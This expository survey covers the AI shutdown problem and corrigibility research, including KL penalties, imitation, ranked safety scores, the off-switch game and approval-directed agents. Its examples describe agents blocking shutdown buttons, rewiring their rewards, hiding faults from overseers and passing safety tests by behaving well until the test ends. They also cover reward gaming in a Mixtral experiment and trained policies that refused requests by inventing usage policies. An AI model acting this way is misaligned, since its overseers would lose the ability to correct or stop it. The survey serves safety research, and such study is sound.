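The predictor used so far only approximates people. Suppose a trusted person never blocks the button, while an imitator trained on limited data gives blocking a probability of 1 percent. Training reduces the divergence of the person from the imitator, which here is under 0.02 bits, so the imitation is very good. However, a policy that always blocks has a divergence of 6.6 bits from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

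Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that even an ideally careful imitator has this problem. Their imitator is Bayesian. It considers every program that could be generating the person's behavior, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the person's actions.

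1. Take any program that the imitator considers.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before. From then on, it searches for a policy that is nearly optimal for the agent's utility function, and follows it.
3. The second program is longer only by the bits it takes to describe the utility function, the event and the level of utility to aim for, plus a small constant for the search. Call this total Δ. The second program's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's.
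4. The two programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.

When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns a weight of at least roughly 2^−Δ to the hypothesis that the person will now act as a near-perfect maximizer. If the agent adopts that policy, its divergence from the imitator increases by at most about Δ bits, even if the person would never behave that way.

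The agent incurs this divergence once, however long it then follows the policy. If Δ is 200, the divergence over the next 10,000 tokens averages 0.02 bits per token, which would look like close imitation. The agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, without using up its budget.

The quantilizer's cap on the probability of each policy makes a large difference here. Suppose the imitator gives the dangerous policy a weight of 2^−200. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing among whole policies would pick it with probability below one in 10⁵⁹. An agent with the same 3.3-bit divergence from the imitator, but no such cap, could pick it 1.7 percent of the time.

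More data barely helps, because it affects the bound only by making new events harder to describe. Simple things often happen for the first time in a person's second month of life, and such firsts become rarer by adulthood. But there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. The moment a clock first reaches a trillion takes little more description than the moment it first reaches a million, and there is always a later round number. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

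Total variation distance, another common measure, would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could block the button 10 percent of the time even if its base were a perfect copy of a person who never blocked it.

No real system can run this imitator, which would have to consider infinitely many programs. The theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy with a small penalty exists. That policy becomes a safety problem if the agent can find it, the agent's budget is large enough, and near-optimal reward is itself dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work on misspecified rewards to argue that the last condition holds. Their theorem is a good reason to doubt that better prediction alone will make the penalty reliable, but it doesn't establish how large a budget is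 safe for a neural network.

### The experiment on Mixtral

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open model for predicting text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the predictor that the agent had to stay close to. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's finished replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received the score as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

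A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. The agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or learned nothing. The researchers instead built an agent that could not exceed a total budget for the conversation, which they set at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies and so more rewards into the conversation. The agents used most of their budget on the first few replies. After that, silence was the obvious continuation, so it used very little of the budget.

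A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to produce conversations that are typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the predictor. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the predictor that imitates them.

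GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained predictor's conversations to the 10-nat agents' 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89 percent of the time. When the researchers doubled the conversation length but kept the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low average divergence per token did not indicate safety.

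The researchers trained the agent seven times on one task and discarded one run because the agent had learned too little. The results support the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. The experiment does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned a high reward.

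### What other work has found about the penalty

The theorem concerns errors in the imitator, but most experiments concern errors in the reward, and they don't show the penalty to be very effective against those either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people and trained policies against imperfect copies of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the score on the imperfect copy at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers the explanation that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if cheating is already rare under the predictor and the divergence is small.

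How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget. They proved this for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, so it doubles the budget worth using and raises the best achievable gain by about 41 percent. A larger budget than the data support risks over-optimization.

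Many developers have weakened the penalty or stopped using it. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models that write out long chains of reasoning, omits it because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which removes one source of exploitable errors. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have also omitted the penalty.

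*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for moving away from a reference policy because it stabilizes training, but occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty would otherwise nearly stop learning. After enough replacements, the policy can be very far from the original predictor without ever being far from its current reference. Even with a fixed reference, the penalty may not have the effect one would expect from its formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several ways of estimating the penalty during training and finds that some are biased, including one that made training partly or completely collapse at every penalty weight tested.

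Cohen and colleagues' 2024 statement that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized to a predictor no longer describes the field. Dropping the KL penalty is easier to defend when a program can check the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks whose answers a program can't check, and trained without the penalty because they had not seen it improve performance. Some of their policies learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then assess their own refusal as appropriate. This strategy let a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by another language model.

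There is still a theoretical case for some restraint. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a capable enough maximizer of a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe, unless the designer specifies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that even with very little of this information, some combination of objective and KL penalty strength does better than acting without any, though the proof doesn't show how to find that combination.

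### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose three models remain plausible, and they give the person a 2 percent, 0.1 percent and zero chance of blocking the button. The imitator then gives blocking the button a probability of zero and leaving it alone a probability of 98 percent, the lowest that any of the three models gives. With the remaining 2 percent probability, it asks a person what to do.

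If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes any action more likely than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, and can't do anything the person would never do. The designer can make the probability that the true model always stays in the set as high as desired by counting less likely models as plausible. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

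The drawback is that the agent must stop to ask whenever plausible models disagree, which will happen most in new situations. In the extreme case, it can't act without help. The theory guarantees that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number over infinite time, so requests become rare, but they may never stop. For example, if the probability of asking falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the guarantee is met, yet the agent still makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

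Later work differs in how the agent handles unfamiliar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask a mentor when its situation is too far from those it has asked about before. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar, which requires that doing nothing is safe.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximizes reward most of the time. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. Long experience makes the loss seem unlikely to the agent in familiar situations, but something new could still trigger it. When the agent's expected value falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of a lasting loss is enough for the mentor to take over.

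Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, for a large enough L, the agent is never the first to bring about any event with a simple description. If blocking the button is simple enough to describe and the mentors never do it, the agent won't either. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L needed for this guarantee. They also proved that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, while needing the mentors less and less often.

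The protection blocks good surprises as well as bad ones, so the agent can't be the first to produce a simple result that its mentors never achieve. The agent is also uncomputable in its exact form. The subagent problem that defeated utility indifference also arises here, since the agent might build a successor without this constraint, and a mentor who then took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

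### Imitation without reward

The simplest way to prevent an agent from exploiting an imitator is to use the imitator by itself. The imitator has no utility function to redirect, so the retargetability theorems don't apply to it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this option in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, but training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

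*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by David Krueger, argues that imitating people can be unsafe because people plan, so a good imitator has to learn something like planning. Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this argument in which the imitator may learn to achieve goals optimally, because that is often a simpler idea than achieving them as a human would. They reply that human planning looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success. They add that a model has to explain all of its training data, and that one predicting ordinary human behaviour in most situations and perfect optimization in a few would be needlessly complicated.

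This reply is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which relies on an imitator giving some weight to exactly such a model, because that weight is tiny. If Δ is 200, an imitator that only samples from its predictions will in practice never act on the model. An agent searching for reward, however, can find the model and make it likely.

Another worry is that an imitator might contain a subsystem with its own goals, which imitates people during training and pursues those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subsystem could only help in training by approving the output of the part that really imitates people. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the subsystem. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the design of the network. Their main argument also relies on evidence about people with ordinary human powers. A million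 fast copies of a person, working together, would be in a situation nobody has ever been in, so the training data can't show what people would do in it.

Even if pure imitation is safe, it limits what the machine can do. Running more copies or running them faster can help, but an imitator has no reason to find a better plan than its demonstrators would. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses this argument to favor a cautious reward maximizer, and gives informal grounds for expecting such an agent to modestly exceed a human mentor. Marklund and colleagues see the promise of superintelligence in objectives based on outcomes. For example, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but nobody can yet demonstrate a cure for an imitator to copy.

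## Ranked rules and responses to requests

A designer who wants results that nobody can demonstrate has to give the agent an objective about outcomes. The designer can make this safer by ranking rules about oversight above the objective, so that no success at the task can make up for breaking them, or by making the agent's behaviour depend on what people ask of it.

### A no-go theorem for a single reward

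Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that an agent that maximizes a single stream of reward cannot meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a certain class of environments. Every environment in the class has three features:

1. The agent can shut down, after which its reward is 0 forever.
2. The agent can rewire its reward, after which it gets a constant amount at every step, more than twice the largest reward it could earn honestly.
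3. Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function wrongly gives them a positive reward.

The agent will not choose to shut down for a reward of 0 whenever it expects a positive total from continuing. Rewiring its reward also yields a higher total than any honest course of action. Suppose the largest honest reward is 10, the rewired reward is 21, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Honest work then yields at most 100 in total, and rewiring yields 210. Finally, Nayebi adds a very rewarding state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and argues that a maximizer will accept the catastrophe to get there. This last argument works only if the agent can't rewire its reward first, since rewiring yields twice as much. But rewiring already breaks the condition that the agent should otherwise pursue its intended goal.

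Any fixed policy maximizes some utility function, so the theorem can't rule out every utility function for a corrigible agent. It depends on two assumptions about reward. Shutdown earns 0 even when people have asked for it, and the agent judges rewiring by the reward it will get afterwards, not by what its designers would think of it. The theorem doesn't apply to a designer who can reward compliance directly and penalize tampering, and Nayebi's own design does both.

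### Five scores in order of priority

The design is for a game with one round. The agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or shut itself off. It gets five scores:

1. *Deference* is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off.
2. *Switch access* is 0 if the off-switch stays as likely to work as before, and falls as the agent's action changes that likelihood.
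3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* is 0 if the action leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and falls towards −1 as it changes them.
5. *Task* is the ordinary objective, with values between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the list and must satisfy

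$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

where *c* is the mildest penalty, other than zero, that the caution score can give. If B is 10 and *c* is 0.5, for example, the weights could be 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1.

In the button example, leaving the button alone counts as waiting. It scores 73 for deference, 42 for truthfulness and 5 for the task, a total of 120. Blocking the button scores 9 for the task and perhaps 42 for truthfulness, but loses 73 for deference and 43 for disabling the switch. Its total is at most −65, so the agent leaves the button alone.

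In the proof, Nayebi compares any policy that sometimes acts without approval with one that waits instead. Waiting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 146 to the total. In the worst case, the change also turns a true message into a lie, which subtracts 84, brings the largest caution penalty, which subtracts 41, and lowers the task score from 10 to −10, which subtracts 20. The total still rises by 1, so the best policy always waits. Similar comparisons rule out lying and avoidable side effects.

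Waiting for people's decisions benefits them only if they decide well. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutting down would have been worth −1. To guarantee that the agent does no harm on average, Nayebi borrows three conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The agent must shut down when told to, the person must order a shutdown whenever that has the better expected result, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average.

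The main drawback is that the agent never does anything without approval. In the version for longer tasks, a single unapproved action counts as a failure. Someone who has to approve thousands of steps is unlikely to stay vigilant.

### Errors and longer tasks

A real system would have to learn the scores, and would make mistakes. For a single round, Nayebi proved that the probability of failure is at most

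$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The Δs are safety margins, based on the least the agent gains by waiting, telling the truth and being cautious. With the weights above, they are 1, 23 and 0.5. The two errors measure how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy and how far the learned total can be from the true total.

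Larger weights widen the margins, but they also magnify errors in the scores they multiply. If the learned deference score can be wrong by 0.01 and *c* is 0.5, no choice of weights brings the bound below 32 percent. The theorem also requires the error to be small in every possible history, although Nayebi's abstract describes it as a mean squared error. A score that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in the rare cases when someone tries to switch the agent off.

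The guarantees for tasks with many steps are much weaker. The margin for obeying a rule now must outweigh anything that could happen later, so the agent must discount the future steeply. Nayebi states that a discount factor below 1/3 can be low enough, but the paper's conditions require one below 1/10. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while the largest possible reward per step is more than 4.5 times α₄, because the three weights above α₄ are all larger. An agent with this discount factor values a reward two steps away at less than a hundredth of its size, which rules out most planning.

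The bound on failure also loosens at least tenfold with each extra step, so over ten steps it is more than a billion times looser than at the first. Nayebi's separate bound on the chance that people gradually lose control is no better than 95 percent for ten steps. The guarantee of a net benefit holds only if the worst expected task score equals the best possible one and the agent makes no errors.

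Nayebi meets the condition about subagents by defining the creation of a subagent to include copying the five scores. Unless designers can enforce the copying, this does not avoid the problem that made utility indifference fail. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for changing the agent's own scores and weights, and says that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

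### Is a ranking still a single utility function?

The agent maximizes the expected value of the weighted sum of the five scores, so it is an expected utility maximizer. Nayebi accepts that the scores are "linearly combined", but argues that the gaps between the weights make the safety scores dominate, and that this avoids the no-go theorem.

The gaps make the safety scores dominate, but the design escapes the theorems because the things it scores include the agent's own conduct. An agent that loses 146 by acting without approval is not indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button, so it violates Thornley's third premise. A single score that penalized tampering heavily enough would have the same effect.

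Under a strict ranking, which decision theorists call lexicographic, the agent compares options by their first score and uses the second only to break ties. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why a large weight can't always replace such a ranking. Suppose that obeying a shutdown instruction earns a bonus of 20 and that each task the agent could finish by disobeying is worth 10. The bonus outweighs one task but not three, and enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the agent would have no reason to do its work well. Scoring obedience and work separately, with obedience ranked first, solves both problems.

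No ordinary utility function can reproduce a strict ranking of rules over all gambles, because a maximizer will accept some tiny chance of breaking its most important rule if the reward is large enough, and a strict ranker never will. Strict ranking therefore violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Thornley's six premises don't include continuity, however, so an agent that strictly ranks its goals, such as discovering facts above saving electricity, can satisfy all six and still block the shutdown button. A strict ranking can make an agent safe only if it puts something about shutdown at the top.

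Strict rankings also have trouble with small probabilities. If every action slightly affects the chance of breaking the top rule, the agent chooses by that effect alone and ignores its task. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive could kill someone. They consider a shutdown instruction easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

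This works if the agent only has to obey instructions it receives. If its first priority were to keep the off-switch reliable, it could spend all its time checking the wiring. Nayebi's switch-access score avoids this by penalizing any change in the switch's reliability, including improvements. But the agent then loses points for repairing a broken switch, and Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make such repairs.

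### Agents that someone has tampered with

Nayebi's guarantees hold only while the agent's scores and weights are intact. If a hacker might have altered them, people would want to check whether the agent will ever break the rules, but Nayebi proved that no program can do this for every possible agent.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its own off-switch if the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent ever misbehaves could also tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The result still holds if the checker can consult the records of current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

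This doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe, and it applies to both ranked and unranked agents. Nayebi instead proposes checking an agent for a fixed number of steps. The test runs the agent repeatedly in simulation and passes it if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter. An agent that disobeys one time in ten would usually pass, although Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of disobeying within those steps. A hacker could also program the agent to behave well until the test is over.

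### What changes when someone asks

In Benavoli and colleagues' ranking, the top score rewards the agent for shutting down when told to shut down and for staying on when told to stay on. They proved that if an agent's preferences about shutdown and about its task are independent, its preference about shutdown must depend on the instruction. Otherwise, for some tasks, the agent will resist a shutdown people want or cause one they don't.

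Thorstad uses a similar idea to argue that Thornley's theorem leaves out the most important case. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he prefers to do so. In Thorstad's view, Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. It shows that an agent that prefers running will protect its ability to run, but not that the agent will still prefer running after a request to stop.

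A request affects the agent's beliefs. It makes a button press more likely and is also evidence that something will go wrong if the agent continues. In the button example, suppose the programmers ask the agent to shut down, which raises the chance of a press to 90 percent, and the agent takes the request as a sign that running might lead to a disaster worth −100 instead of the usual outcome worth 10.

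| Chance of disaster, given the request | Value of running | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 9 | −1 | blocks |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.45 | 3.5 | −1 | blocks |
| 10% | −1 | −0.1 | −2 | −1 | leaves it alone |
| 20% | −12 | −1.2 | −13 | −1 | presses it |

The agent therefore blocks the button unless it takes the request seriously enough. These choices fit Thornley's theorems, which imply that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause a press. Thorstad accepts this result. He drops the requirement that agents never cause their own shutdown and is concerned only with cases where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe.

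A request also becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes can be indifferent to tampering in general but object to it after a request to shut down, which violates Thornley's third premise. But it has to care a great deal. If it doesn't take the request as evidence of disaster, it leaves the button alone only if defying the request lowers its utility by more than 8. If running were worth 100, that reduction would have to exceed 89. Any fixed penalty for defiance is too small when the stakes are high enough, unless requests have the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues give them.

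Respect for requests also leaves a loophole, because an agent that would obey any request may still try to prevent people from making one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will notice a fault and ask the agent to shut down, and the agent can hide the fault with a loss of 1 in value. Being open is worth 5 and hiding the fault is worth 9, as in the original example. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem forbids the agent from preventing requests, but respect for requests already made gives it no reason to obey that rule. It would have a reason if it wanted to know what people think.

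### Learning from the off-switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled an agent of that kind. A robot can take an action that is worth U to a person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U.

Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

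$$\min\{\,E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\;E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It exists only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning might switch the robot off instead, waiting would be worth some average of acting and being off, and so would never beat the better of the two.

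This robot is still an expected utility maximizer, but unlike the usual one, it is uncertain how much utility an action has under its utility function, which is the person's own. If it becomes certain of U, waiting has no advantage, and if the person might also make a mistake, waiting is worse than acting on its own judgment. If the person makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, then with the beliefs above, waiting is still worth 5 and acting only 2. But if the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it bypasses the person.

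Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this reasonable in some cases. For example, they think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. The danger is that a very capable agent might treat its programmers the same way. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recognized that a robot that could get the same information another way might disable its switch, get the information, and then decide.

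Later work found more exceptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that a robot can have a reason to disable the switch when it and the person see different things, even if they share a goal. For example, if the robot can see that an alarm is false and the person can't, it may expect the person to switch it off by mistake. Benavoli and colleagues point out that when developers collect preferences by making people choose between two answers they can't compare, people may choose differently each time. A robot that is certain of what they want will then take them to be irrational and never find it best to defer.

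*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons why an agent might not defer. First, the agent might not value learning. The off-switch theorem is closely related to a classic result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. That result assumes a maximizer that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so an agent designed to replace the maximizer may lack that reason to defer. Second, an agent that does value learning might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

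*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how badly learning can fail when the programmers make a mistake. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, the code has the wrong sign, so the agent thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. A loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the person could gain in the other cases.

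Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because it uses the same faulty reward function to decide. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty agent can find a route on which the button never works, it takes that route. Carey, the author, concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

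### Does deference carry over to new situations?

The robot in the off-switch game must already have the goal of doing what is best for people, and Thorstad's agent must already care about people's requests. A defender of Thornley can reply that it was in doubt whether agents would have these motivations. The dog drops things on command because he has learned to, but Thornley had questioned whether a trained aversion to tampering would hold in new situations.

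Thorstad accepts that an agent that always does what people want may be hard to train. But he thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but wouldn't eat him. He thinks anyone who expects agents to be so unconcerned with people needs to argue for it. It is fair to ask that of someone predicting a catastrophe, but an engineer who relies on an off-switch needs evidence that it will work. Training an agent to be indifferent to how long it runs would depend less on its respect for requests, though Thorstad argues that this makes the agent less useful.

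*The Veto Variable* also treats this as a question of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves as intended during training but pursues a different goal elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved a theorem about this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function that leads to the best behaviour in every situation it met in training. Many reward functions meet this condition, because training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited.

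Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or move to other states it has never visited. If a reward function fits the training and favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a new state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that fits equally well. It favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. With nine new states in which the agent could stay forever, shutdown has the highest reward in at most one tenth of the ways to rearrange the rewards, ignoring ties. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these reward functions, it will probably avoid shutdown.

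This is the relabelling argument of the power-seeking theorems, restricted to goals that training allows. It improves on the original because the rewards in familiar situations stay fixed. But Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the remaining reward functions are equally likely, much as he objected to counting permutations in the original theorem. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably walk away, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. If the remaining reward functions were equally likely, learning not to steal garden snakes would have no effect on whether a model steals albino ones.

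Thorstad is right that trained models don't generalize like this. They learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. Without the equal-likelihood assumption, the theorem no longer shows that agents will probably avoid shutdown.

It doesn't follow that they will accept it. The person with the snake has seen many examples of theft, but an agent may have met few shutdown requests in training and many tasks it was rewarded for finishing. It could treat a request to stop as another instruction to follow or as an obstacle to the task. Thorstad himself thinks there may be a case for giving agents ample experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training.

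## Corrigibility as a disposition that corrects itself

Training is unlikely to produce exactly the right attitude to shutdown requests at the first attempt. In *Corrigibility* (2017), a blog post with the same title as the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that designers only need to get close. He claims that an agent which is corrigible enough tends to become more so, because it wants people to fix its remaining faults.

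### Acting on the overseer's approval

Christiano describes the simplest agent of this kind in *Approval directed agents*. Arthur, an AI agent, has a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano's broader term is "act-based". An act-based agent serves its overseer's preferences about what happens next, not a distant goal. A chess player, for instance, has preferences about the next move, the result of the game and the rest of their life, and an act-based assistant would work from the preferences about the next move. It would use the preferences the player would have after long thought, so they can be well informed even though they concern the near future.

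In the button example, suppose Hugh would rate leaving the button alone 8 out of 10 and blocking it 0, because he wants to be able to stop Arthur. Arthur then leaves the button alone, however likely Hugh is to press it, without comparing 5 with 9. If Hugh presses it, Arthur turns itself off because Hugh would rate that highest. Utility indifference needed carefully balanced compensation to get the same result.

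Arthur violates Thornley's third premise because its ratings take tampering into account. Christiano makes a similar point about Stephen Omohundro's older argument that almost all AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an odd exception, but Christiano expects them to be the normal case because overseers care whether their agents resist modification.

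Arthur still picks the option with the highest score. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about this. One is that an approval-directed agent avoids extreme optimization only because its overseer disapproves of it, and that nobody has said what the agent would do instead. The page also quotes an admission that the key difference from a traditional rational agent isn't entirely clear. The difference seems clear enough for the shutdown problem, because Hugh can recognize when Arthur is blocking the shutdown button and dislikes it. The doubt is stronger for actions that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly, since an agent that searches through enough actions will find some.

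Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, explains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) why Arthur wouldn't manipulate Hugh into giving high ratings. (IDA is a training scheme of Christiano's that Byrnes doubts would work.) Arthur judges plans by how Hugh would rate them now, and Hugh would hate a plan to brainwash him. An agent that maximizes the ratings it will receive, by contrast, has a reason to brainwash its overseer. Byrnes compares Arthur to a man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. The man would love that person's approval but wouldn't want to get it by a trick, because he can imagine what the person would think of the trick.

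Byrnes describes two difficulties that he doesn't know how to solve. A person considers millions of plans a year, so Hugh can't rate all of Arthur's. Arthur therefore needs a learned model of Hugh, which may be wrong. The model is also limited to what Hugh knows, so it can't be used to judge a plan that involves a branch of physics he has never heard of.

Christiano has an answer to part of this. An agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. If an agent is considering an action precisely because it would mislead someone, it can easily predict that the person would object. Predicting the objection is much easier than devising the deception, so a smarter agent should be better at predicting it. Christiano adds that this mostly applies to situations like those in training.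 Elsewhere the predictor itself might fail. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them.

### What the basin claim says

Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so if an agent has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what those are.

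Suppose an overseer rates the importance of speed at 4 out of 10, but an agent has learned 7. If the agent itself values speed at 7, it counts a change to 4 as a loss and has a reason to resist it. If it instead believes that its overseer values speed at 7, it will still work too fast, but it will welcome the correction because it knows the overseer would want it to have the right number.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same end state. Christiano claims that corrigibility has a broad basin, so that many designs with imperfect knowledge of their overseer move towards corrigibility and, through it, towards acceptable outcomes. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

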